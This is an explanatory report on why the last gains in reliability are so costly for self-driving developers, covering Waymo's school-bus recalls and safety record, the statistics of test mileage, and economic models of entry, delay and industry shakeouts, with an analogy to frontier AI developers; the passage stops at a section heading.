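# How the cost of reaching high reliability shapes competition and safety among AI developers

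## Self-driving as a test case

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the driving. In the 1990s, researchers had cars that steered themselves on American highways. The public could not hail a car with no one in the driver's seat until 2020, and then only in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. In between, companies spent billions of dollars and missed the launch years they had announced, and many later gave up.

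They were stuck in the reliability tail, the long and costly stretch of development between a system that usually works and one reliable enough to deploy without constant human supervision. Engineers measure this progress in nines. Each additional nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three.

The history of self-driving matters outside the car business because frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, may also face a long tail of rare failures that are expensive to fix. If the expense of reaching high reliability drove firms out of self-driving, and led those short of money to skimp on safety, something similar could happen in the AI industry, which has a much wider reach.

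### Who catches the mistakes

Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human stays responsible for watching the road. A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no driver inside. The usual scale for classifying them, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page guide from an education campaign, sorts the levels by what the person in the driver's seat has to do. Up to Level 2, that person is driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals", and must supervise all the time. At Level 3, they drive only when the system prompts them to. From Level 4, nobody has to take over, and the guide's example of Level 4 is a local driverless taxi. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describes the levels up to 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor" and those from 4 as "System Drives, You Ride".

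The split between driver assistance and driverless cars matters more than the technology, which can be much the same in both. A company can sell driver assistance at a level of reliability that would be reckless in a robotaxi, because an attentive driver catches most of the software's mistakes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100. One mistake then gets through every 100,000 miles. Without the driver, one gets through every 1,000 miles, so the software has to become a hundred times better, or gain two nines of reliability, for the car to be as safe as before. Passengers wouldn't notice that improvement on an ordinary trip.

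Real drivers are a less reliable backstop than that, because they catch very little once they stop watching the road. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer writing in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, complained that Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system, did not use infrared cameras to check where drivers were looking, as the Ford and General Motors equivalents did.

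Remote assistants, who work in a distant office, help robotaxis that are unsure what to do, but they are no substitute for a driver. Self-driving cars stop when they cannot resolve their uncertainty, according to *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum essay by a former NHTSA safety adviser. Remote staff can then deal with the stoppage. But this safeguard does not trigger when a car is wrong and shows no sign of uncertainty, and in traffic anyone trying to help may have only a second or two.

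### From the first demonstrations to late 2026

In July 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University set out from Pittsburgh for San Diego in a minivan with a steering program called RALPH. The program steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, a little over 98%, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The researchers took over where new asphalt had no lane markings, or where shadows and a low sun interfered with the program. They expected fully autonomous driving in ten to twenty years.

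In 2007 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge. Six driverless vehicles finished a course on which they had to merge, park and negotiate intersections among other traffic, some of it with human drivers. In 2015 a car from the parts supplier Delphi crossed the United States and did 99% of its own driving. That was less than one percentage point above the minivan's figure from twenty years earlier, although the minivan had only steered.

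Human drivers are much more reliable than the vehicles were on either trip. Shladover puts their record in the United States at one injury-causing crash in about 61,000 hours of driving and one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours, or 411 years of continuous driving. Per hour, that is nearly five nines of reliability for injuries and more than six for deaths. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the road trips, which measured human takeovers rather than crashes. Still, a van that needs help for one mile in every 57 is far from ready to drive with no one on board.

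Companies nevertheless began to name dates. In 2015 an executive at the Chinese company Baidu said it would be selling driverless cars to consumers by 2020, and in 2016 the president of the ride-hailing firm Lyft predicted that most of its trips would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* collected both predictions after they had failed. Ford's plan for a commercial fleet with no steering wheels or pedals by 2021 inspired the headline of MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*. Elon Musk went furthest, saying in 2019 that Tesla would "for sure" have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. The Drive's *Elon Musk Promised 1 Million Tesla Robotaxis by the End of 2020* revisited that promise when 2020 was nearly over.

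By the end of 2019, KVIA, a Texas television station, had reported that General Motors was missing its 2019 target for robotaxis, and quoted a remark that they had been "three years away for probably the last five years".

Several companies then sold or shut down their self-driving businesses. Uber sold its unit at the end of 2020, and Lyft sold its own in 2021. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had financed, shut down in 2022. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024.

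Yet robotaxis did arrive, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The company says it provides more than half a million rides a week, which is plausible given state data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses those data to estimate about 357,000 rides a week in California alone that September. Hubbard also notes that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

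Tesla's robotaxi service is smaller and started later. In November it opened its seventh city with no safety monitor in the car (IT之家, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026). Among the Chinese operators, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, and WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later (刘, *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？*, 2026). Baidu's service, Apollo Go, covered 30 cities in October, though it was still testing in some of them, including London (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026).

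Even Waymo, the leader in self-driving, still fails in some rare situations. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had entered an active construction closure. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, the second such suspension of the year. A half-closed freeway is a fair example of an edge case, a situation that is missing from, or rare in, a system's training and testing.

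### What the wait does to firms

Most of the money a developer spends on the tail of rare cases is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover by leaving the market. Pony.ai and WeRide each spent more on research in the third quarter of 2026 than they earned in revenue (403 million yuan against 299 million at Pony.ai), and neither could count on recovering its research spending if it quit.

A firm's runway is how long it can operate before its money runs out. Pony.ai's chief executive had runway in mind in 2022 when, as investors were pulling back, he told all staff that the company's first goal was to survive (潮涌AI, 2026, *小马智行*).

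When many firms in a young industry run out of money or patience at about the same time, the number of firms falls sharply, which is called a shakeout. The most likely example in self-driving is the exit of Uber, Lyft, Argo AI and Cruise within about four years. Shakeouts tend to raise concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Cruise's loss of its permit, for example, removed Waymo's main robotaxi rival in San Francisco.

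Rivals also share a reputation. A shared hazard is a risk that one firm creates but that could partly harm its rivals or the public. San Francisco is again an example. The IEEE Spectrum essay describes a city that was once optimistic about self-driving cars but turned against them because of the sheer number of incidents.

### The argument in five links

With these terms in hand, the case for worrying about AI developers in general runs as follows.

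1. A system good enough for an impressive demonstration is still a long way from one reliable enough to deploy without supervision.
2. Crossing that gap costs billions of dollars, and most of the bill comes due before the revenue does.
3. Few firms can pay so much for so long. The others leave, and the market concentrates.
4. Firms under strain, whether from rivals or from a shrinking runway, may cut safety investment (money, staff, computing power or delay spent on reducing harm) or resort to overclaiming, which is stating more reliability, safety or readiness than the evidence supports.
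5. Frontier AI developers have a reliability tail to cross as well, so their industry may go the same way.

Each link can fail separately, so each needs to be tested on its own evidence. The chain is also weaker than it sounds. If each of the five links has an independent 80% chance of holding, all five will hold only about a third of the time. But a later link can still hold if an earlier one fails. For example, rivalry could squeeze safety budgets even in a crowded market that no firm has left.

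This chain could break in several places. The first link would matter much less if the last nines of reliability came quickly once a system was good. The second is weaker wherever a company can support itself with an unfinished product or a side business. Pony.ai's trucking business, for example, brought in $22.4 million in 2022, about two and a half times as much as its robotaxis. The third depends on the tail staying expensive for everyone. Pony.ai has cut the cost of the parts in its self-driving kit by 70%, according to 潮涌AI. Cheaper parts help a company put more cars on the road, but they do not by themselves make the software more reliable.

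The fourth link is the most contested. The IEEE Spectrum essay predicts that companies will cut corners to reach the market sooner unless regulation and clear standards stop them, and Shladover accuses Cruise of having valued speed over safety. But one of the world's largest carmakers funded Cruise, so a shortage of money is not the obvious explanation, and Shladover himself blames a culture imported from Silicon Valley. The case also gives some support to the view that carelessness is bad for business, because Cruise lost its permit and then its funding.

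As for the fifth link, the main frontier AI developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, Amazon and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, train models that are not far behind. Several companies have a stake in both AI and self-driving: Alphabet owns Google and Waymo, Amazon owns the robotaxi company Zoox, and Baidu trains language models and runs Apollo Go. Frontier developers' finances are very different from those of a robotaxi start-up in 2019. They already sell their products, even though those products still make mistakes, and when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion.

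The two safety specialists seem to disagree about whether the comparison is fair. The IEEE Spectrum essayist argues that cars and chatbots both rely on statistical guessing and fail in similarly unpredictable ways. Shladover sees fundamental differences between manipulating words and driving a vehicle, and wants a far stricter standard for the vehicle. Both can be right, because the essayist is mostly discussing the causes of errors and Shladover their consequences. The consequences matter more for the economics, because they determine how many nines of reliability a developer must reach before it can sell anything. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it is like a driver with a hand near the wheel, while a customer who gives an AI system a whole job and does not check the result depends on it as a passenger depends on a driverless car.

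## Why the last gains in reliability cost so much

A self-driving developer has to pay both to find and fix rare failures and to gather enough evidence to show that few are left. Both jobs use the same cars on the same roads, but their costs grow at different rates, and work on one can undo work on the other.

### Does every nine cost the same?

Andrej Karpathy led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described the job as a "march of nines" in which each nine takes the same amount of work. A working demonstration has only the first nine, or 90% reliability. He thinks his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years.

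If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, and a product needs five nines, then a car that works 90% of the time is only a fifth of the way there, though it looks nine-tenths finished. Karpathy made this mistake himself. In about 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo took him for a drive around Palo Alto, and the car drove so well that he thought the product was very close. One short ride could hardly have shown otherwise, since a car that fails once in 1,000 miles will complete a ten-mile trip without trouble 99 times in 100.

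A company can at least budget for a fixed cost per nine, but Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that the cost might not be fixed. He imagined a car that encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and asked where its developer would be after a billion miles of testing.

If the surprises have 100 different causes, each of which turns up once in 100 million miles, the test fleet will meet each cause about ten times in a billion miles, and with luck the engineers will fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 causes, each of which turns up once in 100 billion miles, the same billion miles will reveal about 1,000 of them, or 1%. Even if the engineers fix every one of those perfectly, the car will meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

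The 100,000 causes form a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare kinds of event are so numerous that together they make up much of the risk. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing the failures may never make a car acceptably safe when risk is distributed this way. The car would also need to notice when it meets something unexpected, and stay safe while it doesn't know what to do.

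Neither account is based on measurements. Karpathy was speaking from memory and wasn't sure how many nines his team had gained. Koopman's example is hypothetical, and the slide that applies it to the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Real roads probably lie between Koopman's two cases, with a few common kinds of failure and a great many rare ones. In a simple power-law model of this, the i-th most frequent kind of edge case turns up c/i^a times per mile, where c is a constant and a is greater than 1. (At 1 or below, an endless list of kinds would add up to an infinite failure rate.) The closer a is to 1, the heavier the tail. At a = 2 the tenth kind is 100 times rarer than the first, while at a = 1.5 it is only about 32 times rarer.

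After N miles, the i-th kind has turned up cN/i^a times on average. The developer has probably met every kind for which that number is at least 1, which means every kind up to rank k = (cN)^(1/a). Assume that engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time they see it. The remaining risk then comes from the kinds beyond k, whose rates add up to about c × k^(1−a)/(a−1). Substituting for k gives a remaining failure rate proportional to N^(−(1−1/a)). (The cut-off at one appearance is a shortcut, but an exact calculation changes only the constant in front.)

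To cut the failure rate tenfold, the developer therefore has to multiply its total miles by 10^(a/(a−1)).

| Value of a | Remaining failure rate falls as | Total miles needed for one more nine | Total kinds of failure to fix for one more nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | N^(−2/3) | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as many |
| 2 | N^(−1/2) | 100 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 1.5 | N^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many | 100 times as many |
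| 1.2 | N^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 times as many | 100,000 times as many |

At a = 2, a developer that has driven a million miles needs 100 million for the next nine of reliability, 10 billion for a second, and a trillion for a third. All American drivers cover about a trillion miles in four months.

The power law can be reconciled with Karpathy's claim, because he was talking about work and the power law is about miles. Work per nine can stay constant if the work needed for each mile and each fix falls as fast as the number of miles and fixes grows. Bigger fleets and better tools for sorting through failures both help reduce that work. At a = 2, a fleet whose total mileage grew tenfold every year would gain a nine every two years. That is about the pace Karpathy remembers, though the tenfold growth rate is only an example. No fleet can keep growing that fast for long, and when growth slows, each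 new nine takes longer.

### What the calculation leaves out

The power law's biggest omission is generalisation, because it assumes that fixing one kind of failure never helps with another. Real software generalises better than that. A car that has learned to avoid people in the road doesn't need separate training for people in Halloween costumes. Patel suggested in the interview that much of the decade lost in self-driving was spent on basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models provide with almost no extra work. Karpathy was not sure how much they really provide without extra work, and thought today's models still had many gaps.

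Software can also generalise wrongly. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman gives a harder example in the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A person stands with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is holding the pole up, this is probably a construction worker controlling traffic, and the car should stay put until the sign turns. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the car has to interpret the combination, and there are so many combinations that Koopman considers the list of edge cases infinite for practical purposes.

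Simulated miles cost a developer very little, and engineers can replay one real failure in thousands of variations. Koopman writes in his slides that simulation scales well but tests only what somebody has thought of. It should therefore help more with failures similar to known ones than with those nobody anticipated.

The power law also counts every failure equally. A developer can do better than it implies by working on dangerous failures first and tolerating lesser ones, such as a car sometimes blocking a lane. But the worst events are often among the rarest. Koopman compares them to lottery jackpots. A record of a million tickets would probably not include a grand prize, so anyone who learned the odds from it would miss the most important outcome.

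These omissions mostly make the calculation too pessimistic. However, it also assumes that engineers fix each failure perfectly the first time they see it, which is too optimistic. Waymo, for example, has spent more than a year on one failure.

### The school-bus problem

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but in September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta failed to do so. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo traced the problem to software that could make a car slow down or stop for the bus and then drive past it. The company updated the software on November 17 and said it believed its cars now handled buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It issued a formal recall in December but declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend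 service in school districts.

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin. By mid-January 2026 the city's school district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, the latest two days before its statement, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Another followed on March 25, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. A few days later, Wired reported that a school district had tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

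Koopman, who cites the Wired report, suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single learned system turns sensor data into driving decisions. This approach produces sophisticated behavior with less engineering at the start, but when the system learns a bad behavior, engineers have no faulty rule to rewrite. They have to work out which training examples will change the behavior. Koopman says that this is speculation.

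William Riggs, who studies self-driving cars at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He argued that the whole fleet learns from each patch and so shouldn't make the same error twice. He had also looked into the Austin incidents and found that they were not all the same, nor all entirely Waymo's fault. This defense is reasonable, but it gives some support to Koopman's view of edge cases. If the incidents did differ, then "passing a school bus" covers several different failures, and a patch for one may not fix the others.

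On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the defect. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars. Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). The problem may now be solved, but the lack of citations doesn't prove it, since schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

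Even a few failures that retraining cannot remove can limit how reliable a car becomes. If they account for 1% of its original risk, the developer can cut that risk at most 100-fold, a gain of two nines, however many miles the car drives.

### Filling the gap with people

Koopman expects cars to need a decade or more to handle enough edge cases on their own, if they ever do. He argues that the industry, after spending a few tens of billions of dollars, has in effect conceded this and now relies on remote assistance for the common sense that the software lacks. Karpathy made much the same point, saying that developers had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted that he didn't know in detail how Waymo's system works.

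If remote staff could deal safely with 90% of the situations that the software has never learned to handle, they would add another nine of reliability. Under the power law, the developer would otherwise have to drive 100 times as many miles to get the same improvement.

Koopman lists four things that have to go right for remote assistance to work. The car must detect that it needs help, which is hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote assistant must understand the scene, sometimes including what happened before the call. There must be enough time, and enough control over the car, to act on the answer. The answer must also be correct, because the car often cannot check it.

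The last of these failed in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so people at the scene also got it wrong. The software had sent the right question to the assistant, which suggests that better software alone would not have prevented the violation.

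Waymo says remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and has helped it expand safely. It also says an outside auditor found its program in line with the industry's best practice. Koopman doesn't object to remote assistance, but he wants companies to treat it as safety-critical, train and monitor the staff properly, and stop presenting it as optional advice.

Remote assistance also adds a running cost to reliability. Research spending can be spread over a bigger fleet, but the wage bill for remote staff grows with the fleet unless each car needs help less often. Companies have to staff for more than an average day, because a power outage can leave many cars needing help at once. Koopman considers it an open question whether robotaxi companies can operate with few enough assistants to make money. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo's service was not yet economical, and he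 expected making it so to be a slog.

### Proving that the car is safe

A developer that has done all this still has to show that the result is safe. Doing so by test driving takes an enormous number of miles because deaths on the road are so rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take, using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

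If a car has a death rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1−r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn). To show with the usual 95% confidence that its car is less deadly than a human driver, a developer needs to drive it far enough without a death that a car as deadly as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives n = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r. For human drivers, r is 0.0000000109, so the car needs to drive about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

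Because r is in the denominator of that fraction, proving each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many miles as the one before.

The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies during them. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Even a fleet five times safer than human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one death in the first 275 million miles.

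A clean record over that distance shows only that the car is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing it is 20% better takes about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for the same fleet. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43. Chance alone can easily move a count of 43 by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is about the smallest that is statistically significant at the 95% level. A fleet that really was 20% safer would pass this test only half the time. Raising its chances to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles.

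Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are about 70 times more common. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a test with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles of driving for the injury rate and 11 billion for the death rate.

A developer can also reduce the test miles it needs by counting what it knows before the road tests start. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) considered engineers who are already 90% confident that their car is 100 times safer than a human driver. To become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human, they need to raise their odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so the road tests only have to roughly double the odds. For the other 10%, Zhao and colleagues assumed the worst case for testing, in which the car is only slightly more dangerous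 than a human driver and so is hard to distinguish from a safe one. Even then, 69 million miles without a death are enough.

With an initial confidence of 10%, the same method requires 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on how confident engineers are before the test, and they need good grounds for that confidence. One possible source is a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, which engineers can check by traditional methods and which stops the car when something goes wrong. Such a system can't stop the car for a pedestrian the car hasn't detected, however, and Koopman's slides, which also recommend a "checker", single out perception as uniquely difficult to vouch for.

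### Every update weakens the old evidence

Test miles are evidence about the version of the software that drove them. Zhao and colleagues point out that if a car killed someone during testing, the developer would have to redesign it, and the data collected up to then could become obsolete. Every routine update raises the same problem to a lesser degree.

Developers make a car more reliable by changing its software, but proving its reliability is simplest if the software stays the same. A fleet that drove five million miles a week (an illustrative figure) would need more than a year to reach 275 million miles without changing its software, and its owner would have to leave known faults unfixed during that time.

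No company would or should do that. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases and argues that safety researchers routinely pool data this way, for example when they study automatic braking across several manufacturers. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. It uses a separate internal process to approve each new release. Pooling seems fair for judging the service as a whole, since successive releases have a lot in common, but it is much less useful for telling whether the latest update introduced a new fault.

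### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's simplest test.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes that cause a serious injury or death, with about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size.

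Waymo made the comparison itself, but journals have published its methods after peer review, and anyone can download the data. The most obvious objections don't make much difference to the result:

- The human injury rate includes a correction for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the correction, Waymo would still have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes.
- Waymo's cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. But crashes in which an airbag goes off are also down by 82%, and airbags in a Waymo inflate whether or not anyone is inside.
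- The human drivers include people in old cars. A study of insurance claims by Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, compared Waymo with recent models only and still found 90% fewer injury claims.

For deaths, however, Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report them separately. At the national rate in the RAND study, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet with the same death rate would have one death or none about a fifth of the time. The national rate is also only a rough guide, because it includes motorcycles and rural highways.

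The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, since many of the same crashes cause both. This is not proof, because a rare fatal failure might not have appeared in the record yet. The record also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little and has suspended its service.

Independent experts have challenged the interpretation of Waymo's numbers more than the numbers themselves. Koopman argues that a dangerous event is a safety problem even when nobody gets hurt, because "getting lucky doesn't scale". Crash statistics don't include a robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting a child. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Nusca that the public expects automated vehicles to be "magnitudes safer" than people. If one magnitude means a factor of ten, Waymo is more than one magnitude better than human drivers on serious injuries (about 19 times better),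 but less than one on injuries in general (between five and six times better).

Waymo could collect this evidence only by putting driverless cars on public roads first. Kalra and Paddock had already concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever other methods they used. A smaller rival with a tenth of Waymo's miles could probably show a large drop in injuries. But human drivers would have had only about 0.3 deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would be almost no evidence that its cars were less deadly. To catch up, the rival would have to pay for a much larger fleet and run it for years.

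## How delay and sunk cost drive firms out

A firm in that position has to decide whether catching up would pay, which depends on how much profit is left once several firms share the market and how long the firm has to wait for that profit.

### How many firms can share a market

Suppose buyers spend a total of S dollars in a market whatever the price, and each of N equal firms pays a sunk cost F to enter. In the standard Cournot model, each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. Each firm then gets 1/N of the revenue and keeps 1/N of that as profit, so it earns S/N² before the sunk cost. Each new firm reduces the others' profits by taking a share of the sales and pushing prices down.

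With N firms in the market, each recovers its entry cost F only if S/N² is at least F. The largest number of firms that can survive is therefore about √(S/F), the formula in Ford and Stern (2011), *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*. Suppose S is $100 billion over the life of the market, in today's money. If F is $1 billion, ten firms can survive. If F is $10 billion, only three can, each earning $11.1 billion before the entry cost. A fourth firm would reduce that to $6.25 billion each, which is less than the entry cost, so all four would lose money.

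Fiercer price competition leaves room for fewer firms. If two firms sold identical rides and kept undercutting each other until the fare only just covered running costs, neither would recover any of F, so a second firm would have no reason to enter. *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry* (Pindyck, 2009) shows that risk makes a sunk cost a stronger deterrent to entry. If investors treated $1 billion of risky spending like $2 billion of safe spending (an invented ratio), the market above would hold seven firms instead of ten.

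The analysis so far concerns the decision to enter. Once a firm has paid F, that cost is sunk, so the firm should stay as long as its sales cover its running costs. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on chemical producers by the economist Lieberman, who found that sunk costs acted as barriers to exit and did not lead to high concentration. But a chemical plant can start selling as soon as it is built, whereas a self-driving developer has to pay for research for years before it has much to sell, and the spending still to come can drive it out.

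### What waiting costs

Suppose a firm spends $2 billion a year towards an expected prize of $20 billion, and discounts future money at 10% a year. If the prize is T years away, it is worth 20e^(−0.1T) billion dollars today, and the total spending until then is equivalent to (2/0.1) × (1 − e^(−0.1T)) billion dollars today.

If the prize is five years away, it is worth $12.1 billion and reaching it costs $7.9 billion, so the firm should continue. If it is ten years away, it is worth $7.4 billion and reaching it costs $12.6 billion, so the firm should stop. The break-even point is 6.9 years. The prize and the annual budget are the same in every case, so delay alone can turn a profitable project into a losing one.

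The break-even wait also depends on investors, falling to five years if they want a return of 25% a year instead of 10%. A start-up with expensive capital may therefore have to abandon a project that a company with cheap capital would be right to continue.

A missed deadline is not in itself a reason to quit. Suppose the firm expected to win the prize in five years but, after five years, finds that it is still five years away. The $10 billion it has spent is sunk, so its choice is the same as on the first day, with the prize worth $12.1 billion in present value and the remaining spending $7.9 billion. The firm could keep missing its date and be right to continue each time, as long as it had good reason to believe the new date, although repeated misses make the next date harder to believe.

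Jovanovic (2004), in *The Pre-Producers*, modeled firms that enter a new industry together without knowing when they will make their first sale. Each firm's wait is random. As the successful firms start selling, the price falls, so those still waiting have less to gain. A waiting firm should leave when its chance of success in the coming year, multiplied by the gain from success, is less than it could earn by putting its people and equipment to other uses.

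The firm in the example should continue only while its chance of winning the $20 billion is more than 10% a year, because waiting costs it $2 billion a year. A steady 10% chance means an average wait of ten years. This is longer than the 6.9 years that made sense with a fixed date, because a firm with an uncertain date might succeed early, when the prize is worth most.

In Jovanovic's main model, everyone still waiting gives up on the same day. An earlier draft suggests that exits could be more gradual if the chance of success first rises and then falls, but that nobody should stay once the chance and the price are both falling. Real firms differ more in their costs and beliefs than the firms in the model. Of the hundreds of firms that tried to make cars in America at the end of the 19th century, about 90% never sold one. Half had spent less than a year trying, but some kept trying for more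 than ten years. Failure is not always this common in new technology. In a sample of 98 American semiconductor start-ups, 89 shipped a product.

In Jovanovic's model, firms leave only because their people and equipment are useful elsewhere. This suggests that a carmaker able to move its engineers to driver assistance will give up on robotaxis sooner than a specialist with nothing else to work on, if both can afford to continue.

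### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

Under the formula √(S/F), a market four times as large supports twice as many firms. The economist John Sutton argued in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* that this is true only if F stays the same. Often F is an endogenous sunk cost, one that firms choose to raise to beat rivals on quality, so it grows with the market.

Developing a better product costs the same however many people buy it. In a bigger market, the improvement wins more sales, so each firm has reason to spend more on it. Its rivals have to match the improvement or lose customers. This spending uses up the extra profit that would otherwise have supported another firm.

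Ford and Stern give a worked example. They measure quality by u, with a minimum of 1, and Sutton's cost of entering at quality u is σ + (a/γ)(u^γ − 1). Here σ is the cost of entering at minimum quality, a sets the price of improvements, and γ sets how steeply that price climbs. With σ = 101, a = 300 and γ = 2, firms offer only the minimum until the market reaches a size of about 1,000. After that they start to outspend one another. Solving Sutton's equations for larger markets gives these results (the fractions arise because the equations do not require whole firms):

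| Market size | Firms if quality stays at the minimum | Firms if they compete on quality | Sunk cost per firm if they compete on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 101 |
| 2,000 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 31.5 | 2.6 | 14,500 |

However large the market gets, the number of firms settles at the N that solves N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2. A higher γ leaves room for more firms, because improvements that cost too much are not worth using to drive out rivals. Suppose each extra nine of reliability multiplies development costs by ten. If it also doubles what buyers will pay, γ is about 3.3 and the market supports three firms. If it raises what they will pay by only 10%, γ is about 24 and the market supports 14.

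The high cost of reliability raises the price of entry, which leaves room for fewer firms. But once every firm is reliable enough to operate, cutting the failure rate by another factor of ten may be very expensive and go unnoticed by passengers, in which case firms have little reason to outspend rivals on it. Sutton's result applies to self-driving only if someone, such as passengers, insurers or the cities that issue permits, rewards reliability beyond the minimum.

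Quality also has to come mainly from fixed spending, such as research, rather than from parts that add to the cost of every car. In *Natural Oligopolies*, Shaked and Sutton (1983) worked out when only a limited number of firms can coexist in a market where products differ in quality. Roughly, if a better product costs little more per unit to supply, the best firms can price it so low that nobody would choose a worse one, even if the worse one sold at cost. If it costs much more per unit, some buyers will prefer the cheaper version, and many firms can survive. Finally, the firms have to be competing for the same buyers. A company whose trucks need different technology from a robotaxi may be unaffected by how much the robotaxi leader spends.

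The film industry seems to have met these conditions. In the 1900s European producers at times supplied half the American market, but by 1920 their films had almost disappeared from it. Bakker's *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* links this to sunk costs that escalated while the American market grew rapidly. Eight surviving companies went on to dominate international film production and distribution.

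Buyers aren't necessarily worse off when there are fewer firms. In Ford and Stern's example, prices rise as the number of firms falls, but quality rises faster, so buyers get more for their money.

### Who leaves in a shakeout

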